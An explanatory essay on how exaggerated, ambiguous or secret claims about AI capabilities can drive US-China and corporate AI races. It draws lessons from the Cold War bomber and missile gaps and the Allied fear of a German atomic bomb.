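# How Exaggerated and Ambiguous Claims About AI Capabilities Feed AI Races

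## Why rivals act on estimates of each other's AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate and fund them, decide how fast to move partly by watching their rivals. A developer that expects a competitor to release a stronger model next month may cut its safety tests short. A government that thinks another country is about to pull ahead may loosen its rules or pay for more computing power. Neither can see everything its rival has, so each relies on an estimate based on public statements, demonstrations, test scores, leaks and guesses about what the rival is keeping back. A wrong estimate can lead to the same spending and shortcuts as a right one.

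A rival's strength is harder to estimate in AI than it was in earlier arms races. In those races, as James Lewis points out in an essay for the think tank CEPA, one could at least count battleships, missiles or bombs. For AI, there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that people can select figures to support almost any story about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

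### Claims, silences and what follows from them

A capability claim is a statement, demonstration, test score or hint about what an AI system, or the organisation that built it, can do. An exaggeration is a capability claim that overstates the capability. Honest mistakes count, because a rival who believes the claim will react to it whether or not the speaker was sincere. Claims about someone else's capabilities count too. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people; the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.) Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that one official later concluded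 the story was a sales pitch.

Ambiguity, deliberate or not, means that outsiders cannot tell which of several capability levels is true, and it can arise without anyone saying anything false. For example, Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that much of the commentary on the gap between the best American and Chinese models is about whether to measure it in weeks or months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent. An official who reads both still does not know how long the American lead would last, because a difference in scores does not convert into a length of time.

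Secrecy differs from ambiguity, because withholding information may or may not leave outsiders unsure about capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation on a problem before it answers. The company said little about its methods. But as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, anyone could see that the approach worked, and competitors turned their efforts towards it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. If OpenAI had also kept the model in-house, its rivals would have faced ambiguity as well.

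One side makes a claim about its AI or says nothing, and a rival estimates the AI's capabilities from that. The rival then responds, for example by spending more or testing less. Better evidence later corrects the estimate, but the correction may or may not undo the response.

The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb had little intelligence about Germany's programme and feared that the Nazis would get there first. The United States responded with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of the country's gross domestic product in 1944. Yet Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after advisers warned that a bomb would take three to four years. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, recounts this history and notes that the American effort let the Soviet Union steal its secrets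 and build a bomb sooner than it otherwise could have. Learning the truth about Germany reversed none of this. Responses to a rival's AI will also vary in whether they can be reversed. A company that rushed its tests can lengthen them for its next model, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Race dynamics and the security dilemma

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to go faster or take more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. The expectation creates this pressure even when it is wrong. If two developers each believe the other is about to skip a month of testing, both have a reason to skip it, even if neither had planned to.

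Developers test less when they are rushed. The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came partly from a funding deadline, so the Osprey is not evidence about fear of a foreign rival. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, infers that such fear would also reduce testing of military AI, whose failures are harder to anticipate. This seems a reasonable inference.

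Race dynamics between states often grow out of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition in 1978. Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that it doesn't explain why a state should mind making its rival less secure, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's reaction, which can leave the first state no safer than before, or worse off. Before Germany used chemical weapons in the First World War, its interest in them came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both armies ended up suffering from gas, and neither gained much by it. The same could happen with computing capacity for AI, because a data centre that a country builds to keep up looks, from abroad, much like one it builds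 to get ahead.

So a state has to estimate a rival's motives as well as its capabilities. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription against a greedy rival is deterrence through more military strength and a clear show of resolve. Dealing with an insecure rival is more complicated, because the same show of strength can increase the fear that drives its buildup.

Arming is not always a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges a buildup by whether it is the best way for the state to protect itself. If the state's situation requires a buildup, arming is the right policy, even if it provokes a war. If the buildup is poorly matched to the situation, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, both the buildup and the race that follows make the state less secure. Exaggerated and ambiguous claims can cause this mismatch by leading a state to arm on the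 basis of a mistaken estimate of its rival.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which borrows Glaser's phrase, some buildups that rest on a false belief are neither suboptimal nor dangerous. The article defends the physicists of 1942, who it says were right to push for a bomb given how little they knew. It is more critical of the "missile gap", the false American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, because the government had dissenting estimates available. On this view, the judgment depends largely on what the state could have found out.

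AI may be especially prone to the problem. The same article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily to copy capabilities that nobody can achieve. A state can also err the other way, by dismissing a true claim and doing too little. In 2022 the article argued that American policymakers need not panic, because the United States and its allies dominated semiconductors, leading research and talent. Four years later, the debate is over whether the lead is weeks or months.

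### Who is competing in December 2026

In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the frontier, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China's field is far more crowded. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive systems, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Releases like this often surprise even experienced China watchers. Anyone estimating China's AI capabilities therefore has to account for dozens of firms, including some that no one is tracking yet.

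Both governments back their AI industries, but they describe the contest differently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. China's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and, Transformer reports, does not mention AGI. The country's latest Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The China scholar Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers and industry were mostly running "several different AI races", over things like efficiency, while a few companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talked about AGI. In September 2026, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI...* described the two countries as racing to build ever more powerful models while voicing worries about the risks.

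The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than they release. In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of four-dimensional spaces, together with a formal proof that the conjecture is false. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof's central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews that the result came from an internal model; the papers also make broader claims, which the Lean proof does not cover. Outsiders learned something about this unreleased system because OpenAI chose to publish its results. Usually they have only the released products, which show the least a laboratory's AI can do but not the most.

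### Is it an "AI arms race"?

Politicians, executives and journalists often call this competition an arms race. Scharre thinks the label is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Military spending on AI also doesn't fit the usual definition. The political scientist Michael Wallace described an arms race as two or more rival states increasing their military budgets abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year when 4 to 5 percent is normal. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the organisation that learns to use the technology.

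The arithmetic holds up on Wallace's terms. With AI at 0.7 percent of its budget, the Pentagon could double its AI spending and its total budget would grow by less than one percent. But the Pentagon's AI budget request, which is smaller than the outside estimate, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, or about 30 percent a year. The Pentagon figures also leave out private money, which makes up most AI investment. Scharre replies that counting private money would make the race bigger but even less of an *arms* race, since little of that money goes into weapons. That is a fair point about the word "arms", but it doesn't settle whether the companies are racing.

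Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because they see no finish line in AI, only a continuing competition in which a lead brings modest and temporary rewards. They also argue that knowledge leaks through published papers, staff who change employers, and "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its followers speed up too. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy.

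Arbel and Tokson discuss a weak spot in this argument, which is AI that improves itself. If each generation of a system quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and the race would have something like a finish line. They doubt this will happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing just as firmly but take the possibility more seriously. They think an AI far more capable than people could arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. For Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, the whole question depends on two judgements: whether AI will be a "super weapon" that eclipses even nuclear arms, and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a Cold War-style contest for advantage. People who judge these differently will keep disagreeing about the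 label, even if the spending figures improve.

Many people in Washington have no doubt that the United States is in an AI race with China. "We are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher," the policy executive Dmitri Alperovitch told a congressional hearing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Others agree that there is a race but dispute who is in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the contest between the two countries began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is among companies headquartered mostly in the United States.

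Even if critics are right that the "race" label is false, people can still act on it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treated both the story of a race and an actual race as possible sources of danger. Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country, rather than falling behind, was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Arbel and Tokson use "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires: each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests in turn, and every round adds evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing towards superhuman AI now but may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed.

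The evidence that this has happened is better for the United States, where opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race story as a political tool that limits what regulators attempt. Some of those opponents would presumably resist regulation anyway, so it is hard to say how much the belief itself adds to their opposition. The evidence for China is thin. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, and China's published plans still contain little about AGI.

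Scharre advises governments to stop announcing an "AI arms race", since doing so may tempt other states to skimp on testing. He would rather they sent costly signals, such as serious investment in AI safety research, which would be too expensive or risky for a government that didn't mean them. But if Alperovitch is right about the race, a government that plays it down could leave its own side unprepared.

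## How overestimates became weapons: the bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in nuclear delivery systems, first long-range bombers and then missiles. The government has since declassified many of the forecasts behind these beliefs, so one can trace an exaggerated estimate from the first sighting, through its effect on the budget, to its correction. Nobody can yet do this as fully for AI. One can also check whether the false gaps caused the American buildup, as people often assume, and they seem to have caused only part of it.

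### Ten bombers over Moscow

On 13 July 1955, the Soviet Union's Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow watched a new four-engined jet bomber, the Bison, fly past in formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence officers reasoned that if 28 Bisons were flying, the Soviets had probably built about twice that many. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA history of these forecasts, concludes that the same ten aircraft had apparently flown round the reviewing stand in different formations and were probably the only Bisons in existence. Arms Control Wonk, in *The Bomber Gap* (2012), presents the show as a classic bogus display. The trick is plausible, but the journalist Fred Kaplan, in an account included in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents, notes that nobody ever confirmed it.

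U.S. intelligence agencies issued joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates, and an agency that disagreed could add footnotes. In 1956 they estimated that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The Air Force at one point expected 600 to 800 of one model alone, the Bison.

The Moscow air show seemed to confirm a bomber estimate that analysts had mostly reached by other means. According to Kaplan, they started from the Moscow factory that made the Bison. They worked out its floor space from captured German photographs, then assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, that it turned out bombers in batches of ten, and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. These calculations rested on a guess about Soviet intentions. American targeting studies had suggested that a Soviet attack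 on the United States would need about 500 bombers, and the analysts were sure that the Soviets wanted to be able to make such an attack, so 500 looked right.

The agencies admitted in the foreword to their March 1956 estimate, which the CIA's historians reprint, that the evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

A small group in the CIA's economic division found the error. The military services were responsible for analysing Soviet forces, and the division had the bomber data only because it was estimating what the Soviet military cost. Its analysts, led by Ed Proctor, knew from other industries how to interpret factory serial numbers. They saw Bisons with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never one ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was evidently making bombers in batches of five,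 at about half the assumed rate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the other evidence. The objection had some merit, but the Air Force could also expect a bigger share of the defence budget if the Soviet bomber force was thought to be large. Army intelligence, whose service competed for that money, sided with the CIA.

Aerial photographs supported the same conclusion. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, the CIA's new high-altitude spy plane, the U-2, made eight flights over Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the planes photographed no Bisons at any of the nine bomber bases they flew over. But the photographs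 could not show what a factory would produce the following year, and the official forecasts stayed too high until the end of 1957.

The Soviet Union ended up building fewer than 100 Bisons. Comparing that number with the forecast of 500 is slightly unfair, because the forecast covered all long-range bombers, including a second type called the Bear. In August 1960, the agencies estimated the whole heavy bomber force at 135, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. By that estimate, their forecast had been too high by a factor of nearly four.

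Meanwhile the US Air Force built more than 2,000 B-47 medium bombers and almost 750 of the larger B-52s. The bomber gap can't account for all of these planes. The B-47 entered service in 1953, a year before Western observers first saw a Bison, and the B-52 was reaching its squadrons around the time of the 1955 air show, after years of development. Air Force staff did use the gap to argue for building B-52s faster, but it is hard to say how many extra bombers this produced.

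### Sputnik and the forecast of 500 missiles

The CIA's economists won the bomber argument in the autumn of 1957, though tail numbers contributed little to the outcome. On 26 August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. Analysts could now drop the bomber forecast and still believe that the Soviets wanted a large force aimed at the United States. They reasoned that the Soviets had decided to build that force out of missiles instead.

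In November 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan says that Air Force intelligence essentially took its number for bombers and reused it for ICBMs. He may well be right, since there was no solid evidence for 500 missiles.

Sputnik showed a real capability, but people drew a false conclusion from it. The Soviet rocket that launched it weighed about 500,000 pounds, ran on super-cold fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, and needed enormous launch facilities. These limits were tolerable for launching satellites but not for a weapon that had to stand ready in large numbers, so the Soviet leaders deployed only a handful and kept working on a smaller successor. The Americans knew that the rocket worked and could see that tests were continuing, but they did not know that the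 Soviets had decided to build so few.

A month after Sputnik, President Eisenhower received a report that proposed a large military build-up in response to the forecast. The report began as a study of fallout shelters and civil defence, which the National Security Council had requested in April 1957. More than ninety people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. The Gaither Committee, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, warned in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240, and to disperse the Strategic Air Command's bombers to more bases, ready to take off within minutes.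 These and other top-priority measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and shelters and air defences a further $25 billion, when the entire defence budget was $38 billion a year.

The same panel complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but still asked for more than seven times as many ICBMs. Its members would presumably have said, like the defenders of the physicists of 1942, that the danger was too great to wait for better evidence. They also asked for more intelligence collection, even at some risk.

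Air Force planners quickly took up the panel's figure of 600 missiles. Their February 1958 memorandum, *ICBM Force Objectives*, listed it first among the factors behind their own plan. Further down, the memorandum listed the need not to divert "unduly large sums" from manned bombers.

### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he liked to say that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". CIA analysts who reviewed the evidence that year accepted mass production as a fact. The forecast of 500 was already more than a year old, so Khrushchev's announcement cannot have prompted it, but the announcement helped to sustain the forecast when little other supporting evidence was appearing.

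In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann quotes Khrushchev's reply when his son asked why he exaggerated. The number of missiles "wasn't so important", Khrushchev said, because what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, four months after the first American one. By the end of that year, the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs according to Thielmann, or four according to the CIA.

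Khrushchev's missile bluff gained him less than one might expect. In the winter of 1958–59 he set the Western powers a six-month deadline over Berlin and a German peace treaty. They held together and the deadline passed, even though Washington still believed the Soviet missile programme was large. His boasts were more useful to Americans who wanted the United States to build more missiles.

### Who enlarged the numbers

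By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists tracking Soviet test flights had counted only six ICBM tests, and none for some time, and they had begun to wonder why there were so few. Air Force intelligence officers thought the CIA was missing most of the tests. Thomas Lanphier heard about this. He was a war hero who worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas, America's first ICBM. Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president, and in August they went to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles asked a committee under an Air Force colonel to investigate the claim. The committee found no evidence for it, and guessed that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

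Lanphier then objected, reasonably, that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. If the Soviets had run only six, they could not have 100 ICBMs ready by 1959 or 1960, so either the test count or the official forecast was wrong. Lanphier believed the forecast, but over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to accept the test count.

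Lanphier had a financial interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, since Convair stood to sell more missiles if the Soviets had more. Sam Altman had a similar interest when he warned of a Chinese AGI project in 2017. But such an interest does not show that a person is insincere, and Lanphier may have believed everything he said. The more general problem, as Thielmann points out, is that the experts who judge a foreign threat often work for the firms or services that would receive the money to meet it.

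In February 1960 the agencies lowered their forecast. They now thought the Soviet programme was "not a crash program" and would produce 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. They had begun to count launchers because a missile without one is no immediate threat. In August they could not agree on a single forecast, and their estimate offered three illustrative programmes and carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force chose the highest programme, the Army and Navy the lowest, and the CIA the one in between.

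This was what officials knew when Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Dulles had briefed him in July, and some historians suspect that he ignored the briefing because the issue was too useful to drop. But Kennedy could have believed the CIA and still believed in a gap. Even the agency's middle forecast was 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the American schedule in late 1957 had called for 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. Kennedy did prefer the Air Force's figures, which showed a wider gap.

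### What the Soviets had

The table compares the main forecasts with later figures. The numbers for August 1960 come from that estimate and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later launcher counts come from the CIA's analysis of the Soviet programme during the 1960s.

| Forecast | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
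| Heavy bombers around 1960, forecast in 1956 | 500 | 600–800 Bisons, at one point | – | 135 (1960 estimate) |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1961, forecast in August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1961, estimated in June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| ICBM launchers in September 1961, estimated that month | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1963, forecast in August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
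| ICBM launchers in mid-1963, forecast in September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 | 91 |

In September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gave the American intelligence agencies' estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, from which the Air Force still dissented. A popular version of the story says the agencies discovered that year that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs and the United States about forty, but the figure of four is a later count that appeared in no 1961 estimate. Accounts of the American total also vary, from about 40 to 57. The United States was ahead on any of these numbers.

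In August 1960, every agency's forecast of Soviet missile launchers was too high. Even the Army and Navy, which came closest, overestimated the number for mid-1961 by a factor of twelve. The CIA came close to correcting the error in May 1961, when its briefing notes reported that it now favoured 50 to 100 launchers but added that a "rigid interpretation of the evidence" could bring the number below 50.

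### Why the correction took four years

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that the Soviet Union, the largest country in the world, did not have the missiles attributed to it. Bird and Bird call this proving a negative, and it required photographs of nearly every possible launch site. The U-2 could not supply them. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he worried about provoking the Soviets. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the most suspicious sites, and the flights over their territory ended permanently.

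Satellites took over from U-2 flights in August 1960, when the CIA's CORONA programme first brought back usable film, on its fourteenth attempt. That one mission yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year, analysts used satellite pictures to rule out one suspected site after another. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, which, together with the other evidence, convinced everyone except the Air Force.

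Yet there had been some evidence against a large Soviet missile force all along. CIA analysts had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Army intelligence argued in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate that this lack of evidence was significant, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The majority called the direct evidence insufficient and made up for this by reasoning about what Soviet strategy required. The CIA (1961) acknowledged in an annex the following June that such indirect evidence played a much larger part in its missile figures than in its bomber figures.

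The intelligence chiefs of the Strategic Air Command explained the blanks differently. They gave briefings, with charts, on missiles that the Soviets had supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Analysts who reason this way treat a failure to find missiles as evidence that the enemy has hidden them well.

Few people listened to the Army and Navy, because it was widely known in Washington that low estimates helped their budgets just as high estimates helped the Air Force's. The head of naval intelligence had also embarrassed himself by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but an outsider in 1960 would have had trouble seeing that and had decent grounds for discounting them.

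Many people never heard of the disagreement. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958, when the CIA cut off contractors, so the last one they saw was from the peak of the scare. After that they depended on Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet attacks, of 150 or 250 missiles, and thought this was cautious, but they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

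Officials who had evidence against the missile gap could not reveal where it came from. In August 1958 Symington handed Eisenhower a letter saying that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he would not mention the U-2 or the American radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. Only a few senior members of Congress knew about the U-2, so to everyone else Eisenhower looked complacent for not believing in the gap. A government that learned from secret sources that a rival's AI was weaker than advertised would have the same trouble persuading its critics.

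Even the corrected estimate aroused suspicion. Until 1960 officials had mostly quoted how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and the public compared this with how many the United States *planned* to build. In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new figures reflected what the Soviets probably *would* do, and that there was no gap. This method was better, but it was introduced in an election year and produced an answer that suited the administration. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing a week later by demanding to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and his committees questioned Dulles with hostility.

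### How much of the buildup the gaps explain

The large increases in US defence spending came under Kennedy, as the missile gap was vanishing, so the false forecasts did not drive spending directly. When the forecasts were at their highest, Eisenhower was president, and he did not adopt the Gaither programme. The foreword that congressional staff wrote for the Gaither Committee's report in 1976 credits it with only a slight rise in defence spending under his administration. Eisenhower had already had an aide find out what became of the bomber gap, and learning that the estimate relied on a second factory that did not exist made him sceptical of the missile gap. By the mid-1960s the government had settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the Atlas's solid-fuelled successor.

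The belief in a missile gap may still have contributed to the buildup. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Programmes like these take years to deliver and are hard to stop. Kennedy had also told voters that the country was behind, so if he had then cut missile production, he would have had to admit that his opponents had been right.

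But there were reasons to build missiles that did not depend on the Soviets being ahead. Some missiles were on order before anyone spoke of a gap. The Gaither panel started from an existing plan for 80 ICBMs, and work on the submarine-launched Polaris was already under way. In 1959 the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that the two sides should be compared by how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, not by their totals. American bombers sat on a few vulnerable bases, so by his argument the United States needed missiles in underground silos and submarines even if it had more weapons than its rival. Kaplan objects that Wohlstetter's case rested on the same inflated forecasts. This is true of its urgency, since the Soviets had only four launchers in 1961 and could not have destroyed the bomber force. By the late 1960s they had many more and might have come closer to doing so.

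The September 1961 estimate gave planners another reason to carry on. In it, the agencies cut their figure for the current Soviet force to almost nothing but still expected the Soviets to have several hundred launchers within a few years. Their forecast for mid-1963 was about right, and some of their later forecasts were too low. The Soviet buildup did come, but later than the Air Force had predicted.

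Service interests are clearest in which threats the Air Force chose to take seriously. It accepted that its bases were vulnerable once it realised that this meant it needed more bombers. It would need extra aircraft if an attack would destroy many on the ground, and keeping some in the air at all times would wear them out, so they would need replacing sooner. It successfully opposed a proposal to put bombers in concrete shelters, which would have made them less vulnerable without adding any aircraft.

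The evidence suggests that the United States would have built a large missile force anyway, and that the supposed gap made it build faster and probably bigger. We can only guess how much bigger. Lyndon Johnson, who had led the attack on Dulles in 1960, told a private gathering as president in 1967 that "We were building things we didn't need to build." By then, satellite photographs had shown him how many missiles the Soviets really had. He was defending the cost of the space programme at the time, so he had a motive to play up how much the earlier ignorance had cost.

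## How secrecy makes rivals assume the worst, and when ambiguity restrains them

American analysts could check Khrushchev's claim that Soviet factories were mass-producing missiles, and every suspected launch site that turned out to be empty was evidence against it. A rival that says nothing gives observers no claim to test, but they still have to decide how to respond. Without information from the rival, they base their estimate on their own fears, their own progress and the danger of guessing too low, and the result can be as inflated as anything a boastful rival would claim.

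Secrecy can also calm a race. If rivals think a country might have a powerful weapon, that country gets some of the protection of having one, and may decide not to build it.

### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. The Allies also knew that the Germans were accumulating heavy water, which some nuclear reactors need, according to The New York Review of Books. Beyond that, they had to piece together fragments of information from many sources (Preston, 2017).

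The Allies also judged German progress by their own. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, took only a few days to work out the basic physics of a uranium bomb. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the two men had learned their physics from many of the same teachers as the scientists in Germany. It was natural to suppose that Heisenberg could do the same work. He probably could have, but he wrote only half a page about a nuclear explosive, in a 42-page report on reactors, and there he described an exploding reactor. Nobody in Germany ever produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The Allies could not know this, and each advance of their own gave them more reason to think a German bomb feasible.

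In December 1941, as the war in Russia turned against Germany, orders went out to stop research that would not produce results during the war, and the German army decided to give up the uranium project. In June 1942 the physicists met a military delegation from the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who was looking for new weapons. Heisenberg told them he doubted a bomb was feasible, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer turned to the V-2 rocket instead. It cost about 2 billion marks, while nuclear research received about 10 million over the whole war. Historians often describe the June meeting as the end of a German bomb programme, but Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never had one and had only studied possible uses of nuclear energy.

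Some of this was visible from abroad. American journals had stopped publishing on fission in mid-1940, but German physicists kept publishing throughout the war, producing some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays. Many were by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the German journals for the first few years of the war, saw no sign of a large project, and later wrote that "on the whole, my findings were reassuring". But a published paper could be a trick. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls, reviewed a German article on separating isotopes in late 1941 and thought it of little practical value, but warned that it might be a "blind". In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper on uranium that suggested its authors were far behind, but cautioned that it might show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance".

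In a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recalled that without "positive knowledge to the contrary" he had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of its government and industry. He thought that "any other assumption would have been unsound and dangerous." Under this rule, a lack of evidence for a German programme could not lower the estimate. The Allies needed proof that there was no programme, and they had to invade Europe to get it.

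In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, to follow the advancing armies and look for German nuclear work. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Heisenberg had met with Speer's delegation more than two years earlier.

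By then the Manhattan Project's workforce had already peaked at about 125,000 people, and its first large plutonium reactor had started up. Popp and colleagues think that cost and momentum had ruled out stopping by 1944. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States was still at war with Japan.

In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Leo Szilard did much of the writing. Both later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That may be truer of Einstein than of Szilard, whose best-known protest, a 1945 petition, was about using the bomb on Japan rather than having built it.

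Later regret does not show that they were wrong to start. Suppose an adviser in 1941 had put the chance of a German bomb at only one in twenty. If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb meant losing the war, a project that took less than one percent of the country's output would still have looked worthwhile. Peierls's findings changed so little because even a much lower probability was enough to justify the project. The fear was not absurd either. Popp and colleagues, who think the threat was never real, still conclude that Germany might just have managed a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort in mid-1940.

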